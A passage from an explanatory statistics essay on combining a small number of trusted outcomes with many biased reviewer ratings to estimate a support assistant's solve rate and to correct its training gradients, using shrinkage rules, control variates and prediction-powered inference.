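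In that simulation, 1/√n is also the standard error of the unbiased estimate. More generally, they found that for independent estimates the squared threshold was close to twice the variance of the difference between them. For the support desk, the threshold is a bias of about 0.07. If the reviewers' bias is 0.10, a standard 5% test comparing the two averages would fail to detect it almost half the time.

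More outcomes lower the threshold. With 10,000 calls it would be about 0.007, so ratings that help a small company might harm a large one that uses them the same way. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) shows the same pattern when comparing simple pooling of trial and observational data with a more elaborate method. For effects that vary between individuals, pooling began to do worse when the bias in the observational data reached somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations with 300 trial subjects, and between 0.25 and 0.5 with 3,000.

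### How bad can it get?

The plug-in rule guarantees a limit on how far the ratings can move the estimate. Its blend equals the outcome average plus λ̂ times the gap. As the gap grows, this product rises at first, then falls because λ̂ shrinks faster than the gap grows. The product peaks when the gap equals its own standard error, where it is at most half the standard error of the outcome average. For the support desk, this means that no set of ratings can move the reported solve rate by more than 0.025.

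Oberst and colleagues turn this into a bound on the MSE. With known variances, it is

$$\text{MSE} \le \left(\sigma_u+\frac{|\sigma_u^2-\sigma_{bu}|}{2\sqrt{v}}\right)^2$$

where v is again the variance of the gap, and the second term in the brackets is the furthest that the ratings can move the estimate. If the two estimates are independent, the bound is highest when the ratings have no noise at all, where it is 2.25σ_u². This bound imagines an adversary who sees the outcome average and then picks the worst possible rating average, which real reviewers can't do. Across all the simulated settings, which varied the sample size, both variances and the correlation, the rule was never more than 27% worse than the unbiased estimate alone. The possible gain was also larger than the possible loss in every setting, although the settings with the most to gain had the most to lose.

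They recommend running a simulation that resembles the real problem before using any such rule. Their simulation, modelled on a large blood-pressure trial, combined 9,361 trial patients with 100,000 patients whose doctors were more likely to give intensive treatment to people with kidney disease. The blend did better than the trial alone as long as kidney disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. Beyond that, it did about as well as the trial alone. A support company could similarly simulate reviewers with different amounts of leniency.

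### Other rules for choosing the weight

Oberst and colleagues compare the plug-in rule with four-odd variants of the same idea, of which these cover the main options:

- Test-then-pool checks whether the two averages differ significantly. If they do, it uses the outcomes alone, and otherwise it pools them as if both were unbiased.
- Clipped shrinkage sets λ to σ_u² divided by the squared gap, with a cap at 1. The squared gap is on average equal to the whole denominator of λ*, so this rule leaves out the extra variance terms.
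- Adaptive weighting is the plug-in rule with the squared gap multiplied by n^(−β), which makes it slower to react to signs of bias.
- Soft-thresholding estimates the bias as the gap minus a set number of standard errors, or as zero if the gap is smaller than that. It subtracts this estimate from the ratings, then combines the two averages as if both were unbiased.

The next table compares these methods for the support desk. Each entry is the MSE relative to that of using the 100 outcomes alone, assuming normal errors and known variances. Test-then-pool uses a 5% test, adaptive weighting uses n = 100 and β = 0.25, and soft-thresholding subtracts one standard error.

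| Rule | Bias 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ, bias known | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4.25 | no limit |
| Plug-in | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Clipped shrinkage | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1 |
| Adaptive weighting | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 1.72 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.21 | 1 |
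| Soft-thresholding | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |

The plug-in rule gains the least when the reviewers are unbiased and loses the least when they are biased. Soft-thresholding does nearly the opposite, and it never recovers at large biases because its bias correction is always one standard error too small, which leaves that much bias in the estimate. Test-then-pool recovers fastest once the bias is obvious, but it does harm at a bias of 0.05 and more than doubles the MSE at 0.10, because this company puts nearly all the weight on the ratings when the test fails to find a bias.

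In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, the plug-in rule had the highest bias threshold in every setting, and no alternative beat it on both the best and the worst case. Test-then-pool did better in those simulations than in the table, and its worst case was close to the plug-in rule's in their main example. But their version set its significance level based on the estimated bias, and their two estimates were equally precise, so it weighted them equally when the test detected no bias.

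Armstrong and colleagues are more positive about soft-thresholding. They compare each rule with an oracle that knows an upper limit on the size of the bias, and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case ratio of its MSE to the oracle's. Their main example is a study of how newspapers affect voter turnout, where the estimated effect of one more newspaper is 0.26 percentage points with a precise method and 0.43 with a more robust but noisier one. The best possible rule has an MSE at most 44% above the oracle's at any bias, and a well-tuned soft threshold at most 46% above. The MSE of a standard pre-test, which is the same idea as test-then-pool, can be 118% above the oracle's and 75% above that of the robust estimate alone.

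Here the gap of 0.17 isn't statistically significant, so the pre-test uses the precise estimate, 0.26. The soft threshold moves the robust estimate only part of the way toward it, to about 0.36. That seems to me a much more sensible description of the evidence than treating a gap that narrowly misses significance as zero.

The two papers' conclusions are closer than they appear, because the researchers use different thresholds and address different questions. Armstrong and colleagues use a threshold of 0.64 standard errors in this example, while Oberst and colleagues use about 1.3 in theirs. A larger threshold gives a larger gain when the bias is zero and a larger loss when the bias is large. Oberst and colleagues also report that some other threshold settings tolerate slightly more bias than the plug-in rule does. A company that mainly wants to avoid doing much worse than it would with outcomes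 alone should prefer the plug-in rule, while one that would regret ignoring good ratings has more reason to use a tuned soft threshold.

### Using outside knowledge of the bias

The impossibility result assumes that the bias could be any size. If the company knows that the bias is at most B in either direction, it can put B in place of μ in the formula for λ* and keep that weight fixed. With B = 0.10, the weight is 0.20 and the MSE is at most 0.0020 for any bias within the bound, which is lower than the MSE of the outcomes alone. The blend remains better until the bias reaches 0.15, so B can be somewhat too low. Beyond that point, the blend is worse than the outcomes alone and its MSE grows without limit as the bias increases, which is why Armstrong and colleagues warn against guessing a bound.

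Past experience can also give a typical size for the bias. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix, 2023) treats each bias as a random draw with mean zero and variance γ². In the formula for the best weight, γ² then replaces μ². If reviewers of earlier products were typically off by about 0.05, sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, the company should give the new reviewers' ratings a weight of about 0.50. This works only if the new reviewers resemble the old ones.

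With several groups of reviewers, one group's generosity might cancel another's harshness. Zhang, Ham and Jasin study the equivalent problem for companies using many past experiments to improve the estimate from a new one. They find that differences between the biases can help or hurt. More variety makes cancellation easier, but the company has to estimate each bias from the same scarce outcomes. If it picks weights that make the estimated biases cancel exactly, the blend reproduces the outcome average used to estimate them, including its noise.

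Their remedy is a pooled rule that doesn't finely tune a separate weight for each source. For cases where the bias may be large, they propose a fixed weight with a gate, which uses the other sources only if a test shows that the bias is small. This reverses the burden of proof in test-then-pool, which uses the ratings unless a test detects bias, and so favours them when the sample is too small to detect any. At the support desk, a fixed weight of 0.2 helps if the bias is below 0.15. With 100 doubly scored tickets, the company could show with 95% confidence that the bias is below 0.15 if the measured bias was within about 0.07 of zero.

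### Estimating many quantities at once

The company may want the solve rate for each type of ticket, not just the overall rate. The impossibility result no longer applies to the total squared error when there are three or more quantities to estimate. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that an estimator can then have a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are.

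Green and Strawderman adapted this idea in 1991 to combine unbiased and biased estimates. Suppose there are K ticket types, and each type's outcome average has the same variance σ². Their rule gives the ratings the same weight for every type:

$$\lambda = \frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(T_{b,k}-T_{u,k})^2}$$

with a cap at 1, which lowers the total error further. One gap says little about whether the reviewers are any good, because it could easily be luck. The sum of many squared gaps is much more informative, since the luck averages out. If the gaps are large overall, the weight falls toward zero. Under the standard assumptions (independent, normally distributed outcome averages with known variance), the expected total error is lower than with the outcomes alone, for any pattern of bias.

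Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, extend this to types with different variances. They choose the weight by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error. Their guarantee for a common weight requires that

$$4\max_k d_k\sigma_k^2 \le \sum_k d_k\sigma_k^2$$

where d_k is how much the analyst cares about type k. This takes at least four types, and more if one of them dominates the total. Rosenman and Hunter (2026), in *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators*, give similar conditions for experiments with several treatments, and point out that researchers can check them once the data are in.

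A method that is guaranteed to reduce error may reduce it only slightly. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues simulated 1,000 trial subjects and 10,000 observational ones. With heavily biased observational data, the total error fell by only about 1% for six groups and 5% for twenty. After a correction that removed much of the bias, it fell by about 25% and 40%. Reducing the reviewers' bias before combining the estimates may therefore matter more than the choice of shrinkage rule.

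In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) use a small set of trusted labels to correct a model's predictions within each problem, then shrink the corrected estimates toward the original predictions. The mathematics is the same if human ratings replace the model's predictions.

### Ticket types that reviewers misjudge

The guarantee covers the total error across ticket types, so the error for one type can still rise. Suppose the company has ten types with ten calls each, so that each outcome average has a variance of about 0.025. For nine types, reviewers' ratings are correct on average. For the tenth, they are too high by 0.40, perhaps because these are billing disputes where a friendly reply hides that nobody issued the refund.

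Green and Strawderman's rule, without the cap, gives the ratings an average weight of about 0.6. The expected total error falls by 47%, and the error for each of the nine ordinary types falls by 70%. For billing disputes, the MSE is 2.6 times what it would be with the outcomes alone. The rule reduces the total error as intended, but it gives the company a worse estimate for the one type where its reviewers are wrong, and the error makes the assistant look better than it is.

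Rare ticket types are especially exposed to bias in the ratings. Rosenman and Miratrix (2022), in *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation*, favour a shrinkage estimator that moves each unbiased estimate toward its biased counterpart in proportion to the unbiased estimate's variance. A rare type has few calls, so its unbiased estimate has a high variance and moves furthest toward the ratings. That is reasonable if reviewers judge all types equally well, but they may well know least about the problems they seldom see.

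The choice of d_k also matters. Suppose one type accounts for 3 of the 100 calls and the other nine share the remaining 97. If the company cares equally about every type, the rare one contributes so much of the total variance that the condition above fails. If it weights types by their share of tickets, the condition holds comfortably, but only because the rare type counts for 3% of the total. Small gains on the other types can then offset a large error on the rare one.

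Rosenman, Basse and colleagues suggest shrinking less in groups where the analyst expects more bias, or using the unbiased estimate alone wherever the gap exceeds some limit. With only ten calls per type, though, the standard error of each gap is about 0.16, so the company would often miss even a bias of 0.30. It would do better to use what it knows about the tickets, and make extra calls for the kinds that reviewers can't check from the text, for example. Rosenman and Miratrix recommend designing the unbiased sample so that it would still be usable without the biased data. For the support desk, that means calling enough customers of each important type to estimate its solve rate from the calls alone.

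## Using ratings to reduce noise without adding bias

A weighted average of outcomes and ratings always includes some of the reviewers' bias, because it treats the ratings as measurements of the solve rate. The company can avoid this by using the ratings only to check whether the 100 tickets it called about were easier or harder than usual.

Suppose 55 of the 100 customers report that the fix worked. Reviewers gave those 100 answers an average rating of 0.62 and gave the other 10,000 an average of 0.60. The called tickets apparently went a little better than the rest, so 0.55 is probably too high. Whether reviewers are generous doesn't matter, because they were equally generous to both groups. The corrected estimate is

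$$\hat q = \bar y_n + b\,(\bar h_N - \bar h_n)$$

where ȳ_n and h̄_n are the average outcome and average rating on the n called tickets, h̄_N is the average rating on the N others, and b sets how strongly to correct. With b = 1.49, which is the best value here, the estimate is 0.55 + 1.49 × (0.60 − 0.62), or about 0.52.

Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate. It must be correlated with the quantity of interest, and its own mean must be known or easy to estimate separately.

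To see why the bias cancels, write the expected rating as q + μ, where q is the true solve rate. Both rating averages have this expected value, so

$$E[\hat q] = q + b\,\big[(q+\mu)-(q+\mu)\big] = q$$

This holds for any μ and for any b that the company fixes in advance, even if the bias varies from ticket to ticket. Reviewers may favour chatty answers and overlook missing refunds, but if the company picks its 100 tickets at random, both groups contain the same share of chatty answers and refund disputes on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the same result for using human labels to correct a biased automatic metric, whereas here the human ratings are the biased signal.

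### How much noise the ratings remove

The called tickets' outcomes and ratings are correlated, while the other 10,000 ratings are independent of both. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n} - \frac{2b\,C}{n} + b^2\sigma_h^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)$$

where σ_y² and σ_h² are the variances of single outcomes and ratings and C is their covariance. This is a parabola in b, with its lowest point at

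$$b^* = \frac{C}{\sigma_h^2}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*, derive the same formulas for training gradients. The first factor of b* is the slope of the best straight line for predicting outcomes from ratings. Here it is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, so a ticket rated 0.1 higher is about 15 percentage points more likely to have been solved. The second factor discounts the correction slightly because the pool of ratings is finite.

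| Coefficient b | Variance | Equivalent number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcomes alone) | 0.00250 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.00200 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.00170 | 147 |
| 1.49 (best) | 0.00161 | 155 |
| 2 | 0.00172 | 146 |
| 3 | 0.00254 | 99 |

The ratings are worth about 55 extra phone calls, and b doesn't have to be very accurate to get most of this. But they can't do much better. With unlimited ratings the variance falls only to S/n, where S is the residual variance, the part of the outcome's variance that ratings can't explain:

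$$S = \sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2) = 0.25\,(1-0.36) = 0.16, \qquad \frac{S}{n} = 0.0016$$

The company is almost at this floor. Even 1,000 ratings would have brought the variance down to 0.00168. To reduce the variance much further, the company needs more outcomes, or ratings that correlate more strongly with outcomes. The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 removes at most 9% of the variance, and halving the variance takes a correlation of about 0.71.

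*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this squared correlation to plan sample sizes. For a standard error of 0.02, the company needs 625 outcomes without ratings, or 400 with unlimited ratings.

With a bias of 0.10, the best weighted average of the 100 outcomes and 10,000 ratings had an MSE of 0.0020, and finding its weight required knowing the size of the bias. The control variate had an MSE of 0.0016 and didn't require knowing the bias. A weighted average can get below the floor if the bias is small, but the estimate is then biased.

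Ratings can also be useful when their overall correlation with outcomes is low. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a signal that rises with the outcome in half of the cases and falls with it in the other half. The overall covariance is zero, so the best b is zero and the signal appears worthless. Using the signal only in the half where it rises with the outcome reduces the variance, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as the same filter applies to checked and unchecked cases. At the support desk, ratings might rise with outcomes on login tickets but fall with them on billing disputes. A separate b for each type would use both patterns, but the company would have fewer calls from which to estimate each b.

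### Prediction-powered and doubly robust estimation

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose the version with b = 1. Their trusted signal is a laboratory or field measurement and their cheap one is a machine-learning prediction, so human ratings take the place of the predictions here. With b = 1 the estimate can also be written as

$$\hat q = \bar h_N - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-y_i)$$

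which is the average rating minus the measured bias. In the example, this is 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction the rectifier, and extend it from averages to medians and regression coefficients by correcting the gradient of the loss function that defines each of them. They note that survey statisticians already knew the estimator for averages as the difference estimator.

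Fixing b at 1 can make the estimate worse than using the outcomes alone. If reviewers rated answers from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the correlation would still be 0.6, but the variance of the estimate would be 0.0066, more than two and a half times that of the outcomes alone. A poor predictor causes the same problem. In a simulation with 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled cases, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a typical error (the square root of the MSE) of 0.296 from the labels alone, 0.309 after correcting with a crude step function, and 0.113 with the ideal predictor. PPI++, an updated method, therefore estimates b from the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that this is equivalent to another survey method, the generalized regression estimator.

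They also describe prediction-powered inference as a special case of a doubly robust estimator from causal inference, augmented inverse probability weighting. For the support desk, it would be

$$\hat q_{DR} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}\left[m(h_i)+\frac{R_i}{e_i}\big(y_i-m(h_i)\big)\right]$$

Here m(h_i) is the predicted chance that ticket i was solved given its rating, R_i is 1 if the company learned its outcome and 0 otherwise, and e_i is the probability of learning it. The estimator starts with a prediction for every ticket, then uses the called tickets to correct the predictions.

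"Doubly robust" means that in large samples the estimate is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If the probabilities are right, errors in the predictions cancel. If the predictions are right on average at each rating, the correction averages to zero even with the wrong probabilities, provided that whether the company learns an outcome depends only on the rating. A company that draws its calls at random knows e_i, so it can afford poor predictions. With equal probabilities and m(h) = 1.5h, the formula reproduces the estimate above exactly. (The coefficient is 1.5 here instead of 1.49 because the first term averages over all 10,100 tickets, including the called ones.)

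### Correcting the training gradient

The same correction works for a policy gradient. Let g_y be one ticket's contribution to the gradient when the reward is its outcome, and g_h its contribution when the reward is its rating. The company computes

$$\hat g = \bar g_{y,n} + b\,(\bar g_{h,N}-\bar g_{h,n})$$

In the terse-or-chatty example, the true gradient is +0.025 and ratings alone give −0.025, so using them as the reward would train the assistant in the wrong direction. In the combined estimate, this wrong gradient appears in both rating averages and cancels. With the average reward subtracted from each score, 100 outcomes alone give a standard error of 0.025 and the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Adding the ratings with the best b, about 1.65, lowers the standard error to 0.019 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 9%.

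Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, test this idea on simulated robots. The expensive signal comes from a target environment and the cheap one from a simulator with the wrong physics, which plays the role of the ratings here. The main practical difficulty is to make the two signals correlated. After each run in the target environment, the algorithm starts the simulator in the same initial state and reuses the same random numbers for choosing actions. It then adds many independent simulator runs to estimate the simulator's mean. (Support tickets don't need this trick, since an outcome and a rating of the same answer are already paired.)

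They prove that training converges to a policy where the true gradient is zero, however wrong the simulator is. They also show that the noise term in their bound on convergence speed shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². The proof assumes a nonzero correlation and uses the best coefficient, which the algorithm has to estimate in practice.

The experiments used three standard walking and running tasks, with gravity or friction in the target environment ranging from half to five times the simulator's value. Each update used 100 samples from the target environment and up to 100 times as many from the simulator. Each setting was run with 20 random seeds.

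On two of the tasks, the method significantly beat training on target samples alone in all eight settings where gravity or friction was within a factor of two of the simulator's value. No other method did so in all eight, although some gained more in particular settings. At five times the simulator's value, the correlation collapsed and the method did about as well as target samples alone. On the third task, where simulator data tended to be harmful, the method neither helped nor hurt much at the smaller differences, while training only on the simulator made the policy significantly worse.

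Liu and colleagues also counted collapses, where a method's median final score fell below half that of training on target samples alone. The control variate collapsed in one of the 15 main settings, and training only on the simulator collapsed in five. In 24 further settings with fewer seeds, the control variate collapsed in one and simulator-only training in eight.

A more extreme test reversed the sign of the simulator's reward. An agent trained only on the simulator learned to end each episode as quickly as possible, but the control variate did substantially better than either source alone. A negative correlation is as informative as an equally strong positive one, because b becomes negative. By the same logic, reviewers who reliably prefer worse answers would be about as useful as those who reliably prefer better ones, but reviewers who rate at random would be useless.

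I would be cautious about using this method for phone calls. The benefit was largest with 100 or 200 target samples per update and mostly disappeared above 500, so the method suits settings where outcomes are scarce. But it needs new outcomes at every update, and a training run with up to a million target samples has up to about 10,000 updates at 100 samples each. A company with 100 follow-up calls in total can correct one gradient, or a few very noisy ones. The method is much more practical where a script can check a small share of answers at each update.

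The gains are much larger when the plentiful signal correlates more strongly with the scarce one. Ciosek and colleagues predict each training example's gradient using low-precision arithmetic, and the predictions explain about 98% of the variance in the exact gradients. Combining 16 exact gradients with 332 predictions works about as well as using 16 times as many exact gradients. In one training window, this multiplier fell to about seven on average because the predictions came from an increasingly outdated copy of the model. Adding the support desk's ratings, which have a squared correlation of 0.36 with outcomes, works about as well as having 1.55 times as many outcomes.

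*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) compares the control variate correction with mixing real and simulated data when learning a value function, which predicts the total reward to expect from a given situation. On a simulated humanoid, mixing was more accurate with the smallest amount of real data, but the control variate overtook it at around 2,000 real samples and kept improving. The control variate was also more accurate than real data alone at every sample size. Mixing with 80% of the weight on simulated data helped at first, then levelled off at a higher error than real data alone. This is the pattern to expect when mixing leaves a bias in place and the control variate removes it.

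### Why a biased baseline does no harm

Most policy gradient methods already use a control variate. Before each update they subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of how well the agent normally does in that situation. An answer to an easy ticket then has to beat a high standard to count as good. If the baseline v(s) depends on the ticket s but not on the answer a, its effect on the expected gradient is

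$$E\big[v(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = v(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever θ is. Nothing here requires v(s) to be accurate.

The company can therefore build a baseline from its generous reviewers' ratings. The standard error of the terse-or-chatty gradient is 0.0249 with the correct baseline of 0.50 and 0.0254 with the average rating of 0.60. Even a baseline of 0.90, which is far too high, gives a standard error of 0.032, compared with 0.035 for no baseline. The expected gradient is +0.025 in every case.

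A baseline that depends on the answer can bias the gradient. If the company subtracts each answer's own rating from its outcome, it rewards the assistant both for solving tickets and for getting low ratings. In the example, this doubles the gradient in the right direction, but only because the reviewers prefer the worse style. With accurate reviewers, it would remove the gradient entirely.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, take advantage of the tolerance for bias. Developers training reasoning models usually sample only a few answers to each question, so the average reward for one question is a noisy baseline. The average over the whole batch is much steadier, but it is biased for any question that is easier or harder than the rest. Zeng and colleagues blend the two, giving the batch average a share of roughly

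$$\frac{v}{v+s}$$

where v is the variance of a question's own average and s is the variance of the true success rates across questions. They leave out the reward of the answer being scored, along with anything else that depends on it, since otherwise the baseline would depend on the answer.

Suppose the assistant writes four answers to each of 64 tickets, with an average solve rate of 0.50 and a variance of 0.05 in solve rates between tickets. The batch average then gets a weight of about 0.56 in the baseline. If the other three answers to a ticket all worked, the baseline for the fourth is 0.72, which lies between the batch average of 0.50 and the overconfident estimate of 1 from those three answers alone. When the goal was to estimate solve rates, shrinkage made the estimates worse for some ticket types. In a baseline, the same errors add some noise but don't change which answers training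 favours on average.

In four training runs, this reduced gradient variance by 11% to 67% compared with using each question's average alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small model trained with two answers per question reached 55.2% accuracy, against 54.8% for the next-best baseline. With eight answers, the figures were 58.9% and 58.3%. These improvements are small but require almost no extra computation.

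An unbiased gradient can still be noisier than before. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, give an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0. If the agent chooses the better action 80% of the time, subtracting the exact expected reward multiplies the variance by nine. (Without the baseline, the bad action contributes nothing because its reward is zero. With it, the agent's rare bad choices produce large updates.)

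Their own method lets the control variate depend on the action by adding back its average effect, which they calculate from the policy's probabilities. On mathematics problems, they use a critic, a model trained to predict how attempts will turn out. At the first update, a baseline that ignored the action reduced the variance by about 30%, and the full method reduced it further for two of three model sizes. They also tried using the critic's predictions directly as the training signal, which did better at first but then slowed down while the unbiased version kept improving.

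### What breaks the guarantee

The bias cancels only if reviewers make the same average error in the two groups of tickets, and if the called tickets are typical. In the earlier example where customers with solved tickets were more likely to answer the phone, 67% of the called tickets were solved and their ratings averaged 0.64. Because these ratings are higher than usual, the control variate lowers the estimate, but only from 0.67 to 0.61, and the true value is 0.50. It removes 36% of the error, which is again the squared correlation. Double robustness doesn't help either, since the chance of answering depends on the outcome itself.

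Ratings gathered under another policy cause a similar problem. Suppose the 10,000 ratings come from an older version of the assistant that gave chatty answers 80% of the time. These ratings average 0.63 instead of 0.60, so the correction makes the current assistant's estimated solve rate about 0.045 too high, even though the older version solved fewer tickets.

If the versions differ only in how often they use each style, the company can reweight the old ratings, counting each chatty ticket 0.5/0.8 times and each terse one 0.5/0.2 times. Hemo and colleagues reweight simulated data this way, estimating the weights by training a classifier to tell real cases from simulated ones. They warn that data from two policies may overlap so little that the method discards much of it. If the old assistant never gave terse answers, no weights can fix the estimate. Every training update creates a slightly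 different policy, so the ratings must be updated too, which a reward model can do immediately but human reviewers need time to do.

Estimating b on the same cases that it corrects causes a less obvious problem. A few unusual tickets can change both b and the rating gap that b multiplies, so the errors no longer average out. Mani and colleagues show that the estimate is then biased in general, and that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time when a whole predictor, not just b, came from the same labels.

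The standard remedy is cross-fitting, in which the company splits its calls into halves, estimates b on each half, applies each estimate to the other half, and averages the two results. In the simulation just mentioned, cross-fitting the predictor raised coverage to 94%. Ciosek and colleagues use a simpler method during training. They calculate b from past batches, apply it to the current one, and only then update it. Liu and colleagues include the current batch in their running estimate of the coefficient, so their practical algorithm loses the exact guarantee. They suggest that noise in this coefficient may explain some of the instability they saw at the largest friction gap.

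### When outcomes alone do better

In large samples, PPI++ never does worse than using outcomes alone, because b tends to zero if the ratings are useless. But the method is most attractive when outcomes are scarce, and Mani and colleagues question whether a sample too small to measure the solve rate can reliably measure the quality of the ratings. They calculate the exact variance for small samples, assuming an unlimited supply of ratings.

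For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats outcomes alone only if the correlation is stronger than 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, the threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2), because each estimate of b uses only half the data.

| Outcomes n | Correlation needed | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The support desk's correlation of 0.6 is far above the threshold for 100 calls. If its data were normally distributed, having to estimate b would raise the variance from 0.0016 to only about 0.00163, or 0.00167 with cross-fitting. For a single ticket type with ten calls, using the ratings with cross-fitting would reduce the variance by only about 2%. The company would do better to estimate b from the other 90 calls, if it is willing to assume that ratings track outcomes about equally well across types.

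Any method that uses the data alone to determine whether it is above the threshold runs into the same problem. Mani and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a plausible range for the accuracy of the cheap labels. In their example with yes-or-no labels, no method was best across the whole range with 20 outcomes, but PPI++ was best across it with 50.

Even a perfectly chosen b has limited benefit. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies the case where developers use one language model to judge another and correct the judge with a few trusted labels. It shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

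A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers a share q of questions correctly and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts are also right a share q of the time. The judge is most informative if all its mistakes are of one kind, rejecting correct answers. Its squared correlation with the truth is then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{2q-1}{2q}$$

which is always below one half. For q = 0.9 it is 0.44, so the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. If its mistakes were spread evenly over correct and incorrect answers, it would save much less. The arithmetic is the same for human reviewers who give yes-or-no verdicts on whether a ticket was solved. Once the assistant solves tickets more reliably than reviewers can tell solved ones from unsolved ones, their verdicts can't replace more than half of the phone calls.

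### Splitting a budget between ratings and outcomes

So far the ratings have been free. If the company has to pay for both signals, it needs to decide how many tickets to rate and how many of those to check. Let M = n + N be the total number of rated tickets. The variance with the best b can be rearranged as

$$\text{Var}(\hat q) = \sigma_y^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{M}\right]$$

The first term is the noise that only outcomes can reduce, and the second is the noise that ratings can reduce. If an outcome costs c_y and a rating costs c_h, the total cost is c_y n + c_h M. At the best split, the last dollar spent on outcomes reduces the variance by as much as the last dollar spent on ratings:

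$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{c_y\,n^2} = \frac{\rho^2}{c_h\,M^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{n}{n+N} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}\cdot\frac{c_h}{c_y}}$$

Suppose a follow-up call costs as much as 100 ratings and the company's budget would cover 10,000 ratings. The formula gives the share of rated tickets that should get a call as √(1.78/100), or 0.133. The company should therefore rate about 698 tickets and call about 93 of those customers, for a variance of 0.00185. Spending the whole budget on calls would yield 100 outcomes and a variance of 0.0025, so using ratings reduces the variance by 26% with seven fewer calls.

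In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) solve the general problem, in which several cheap signals have different prices. In their main setting, a human expert or a powerful model gives the trusted score, and smaller models give the cheap ones. Their method chooses which signals to collect together and on how many cases. A support company could use it to divide its budget among phone calls, senior reviewers and a reward model. The best split depends on correlations that the company doesn't know in advance, so Cowen-Breen and colleagues suggest estimating them from a small initial sample or an older labelled dataset.

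Sometimes the best number of ratings is zero. Substituting the best split back into the variance shows that, relative to spending the whole budget on outcomes, it is

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,\sqrt{c_h/c_y}\right)^2$$

If the correlation between ratings and outcomes is 0.6, buying ratings reduces the variance only when an outcome costs more than nine times as much as a rating. At ten times as much, the reduction is just 2%, which would hardly justify collecting them. If the correlation is 0.9, ratings are worth buying once an outcome costs more than about two and a half times as much as a rating.

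## Accepting a controlled amount of bias in training updates

With 100 follow-up calls, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the variance of the estimated solve rate below S/n, or 0.0016. Frankel and colleagues' method, ABC-Align, gets below this limit by accepting some of the ratings' bias, and adjusts how much it accepts during training. In most of their experiments the roles are again reversed, with people supplying the trusted labels and a model called the teacher supplying the cheap ones, but the mathematics is the same.

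For one training update, the company computes

$$\hat g = \bar g_{h,n} + a\,(\bar g_{y,n}-\bar g_{h,n}) + b\,(\bar g_{h,N}-\bar g_{h,n})$$

The first average is the gradient on the n doubly scored tickets with ratings as the reward. The term with a moves it part of the way toward the gradient from outcomes on the same tickets. The term with b is the control variate. Setting a = 1 gives the earlier unbiased estimate, while a = 0 and b = 1 gives the estimate from ratings alone.

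Let g be the true gradient and B the average error of the rating gradient. The term with b averages zero, so

$$E[\hat g] = (g+B) + a\,\big[g-(g+B)\big] = g + (1-a)B$$

The bias depends only on a, which leaves b free to reduce noise.

### The best weight on the trusted signal

If ratings are unlimited, the best b for a given a is (1 − a) + aC/σ_h², where C and σ_h² are the covariance and rating variance, now for gradients. Substituting this gives

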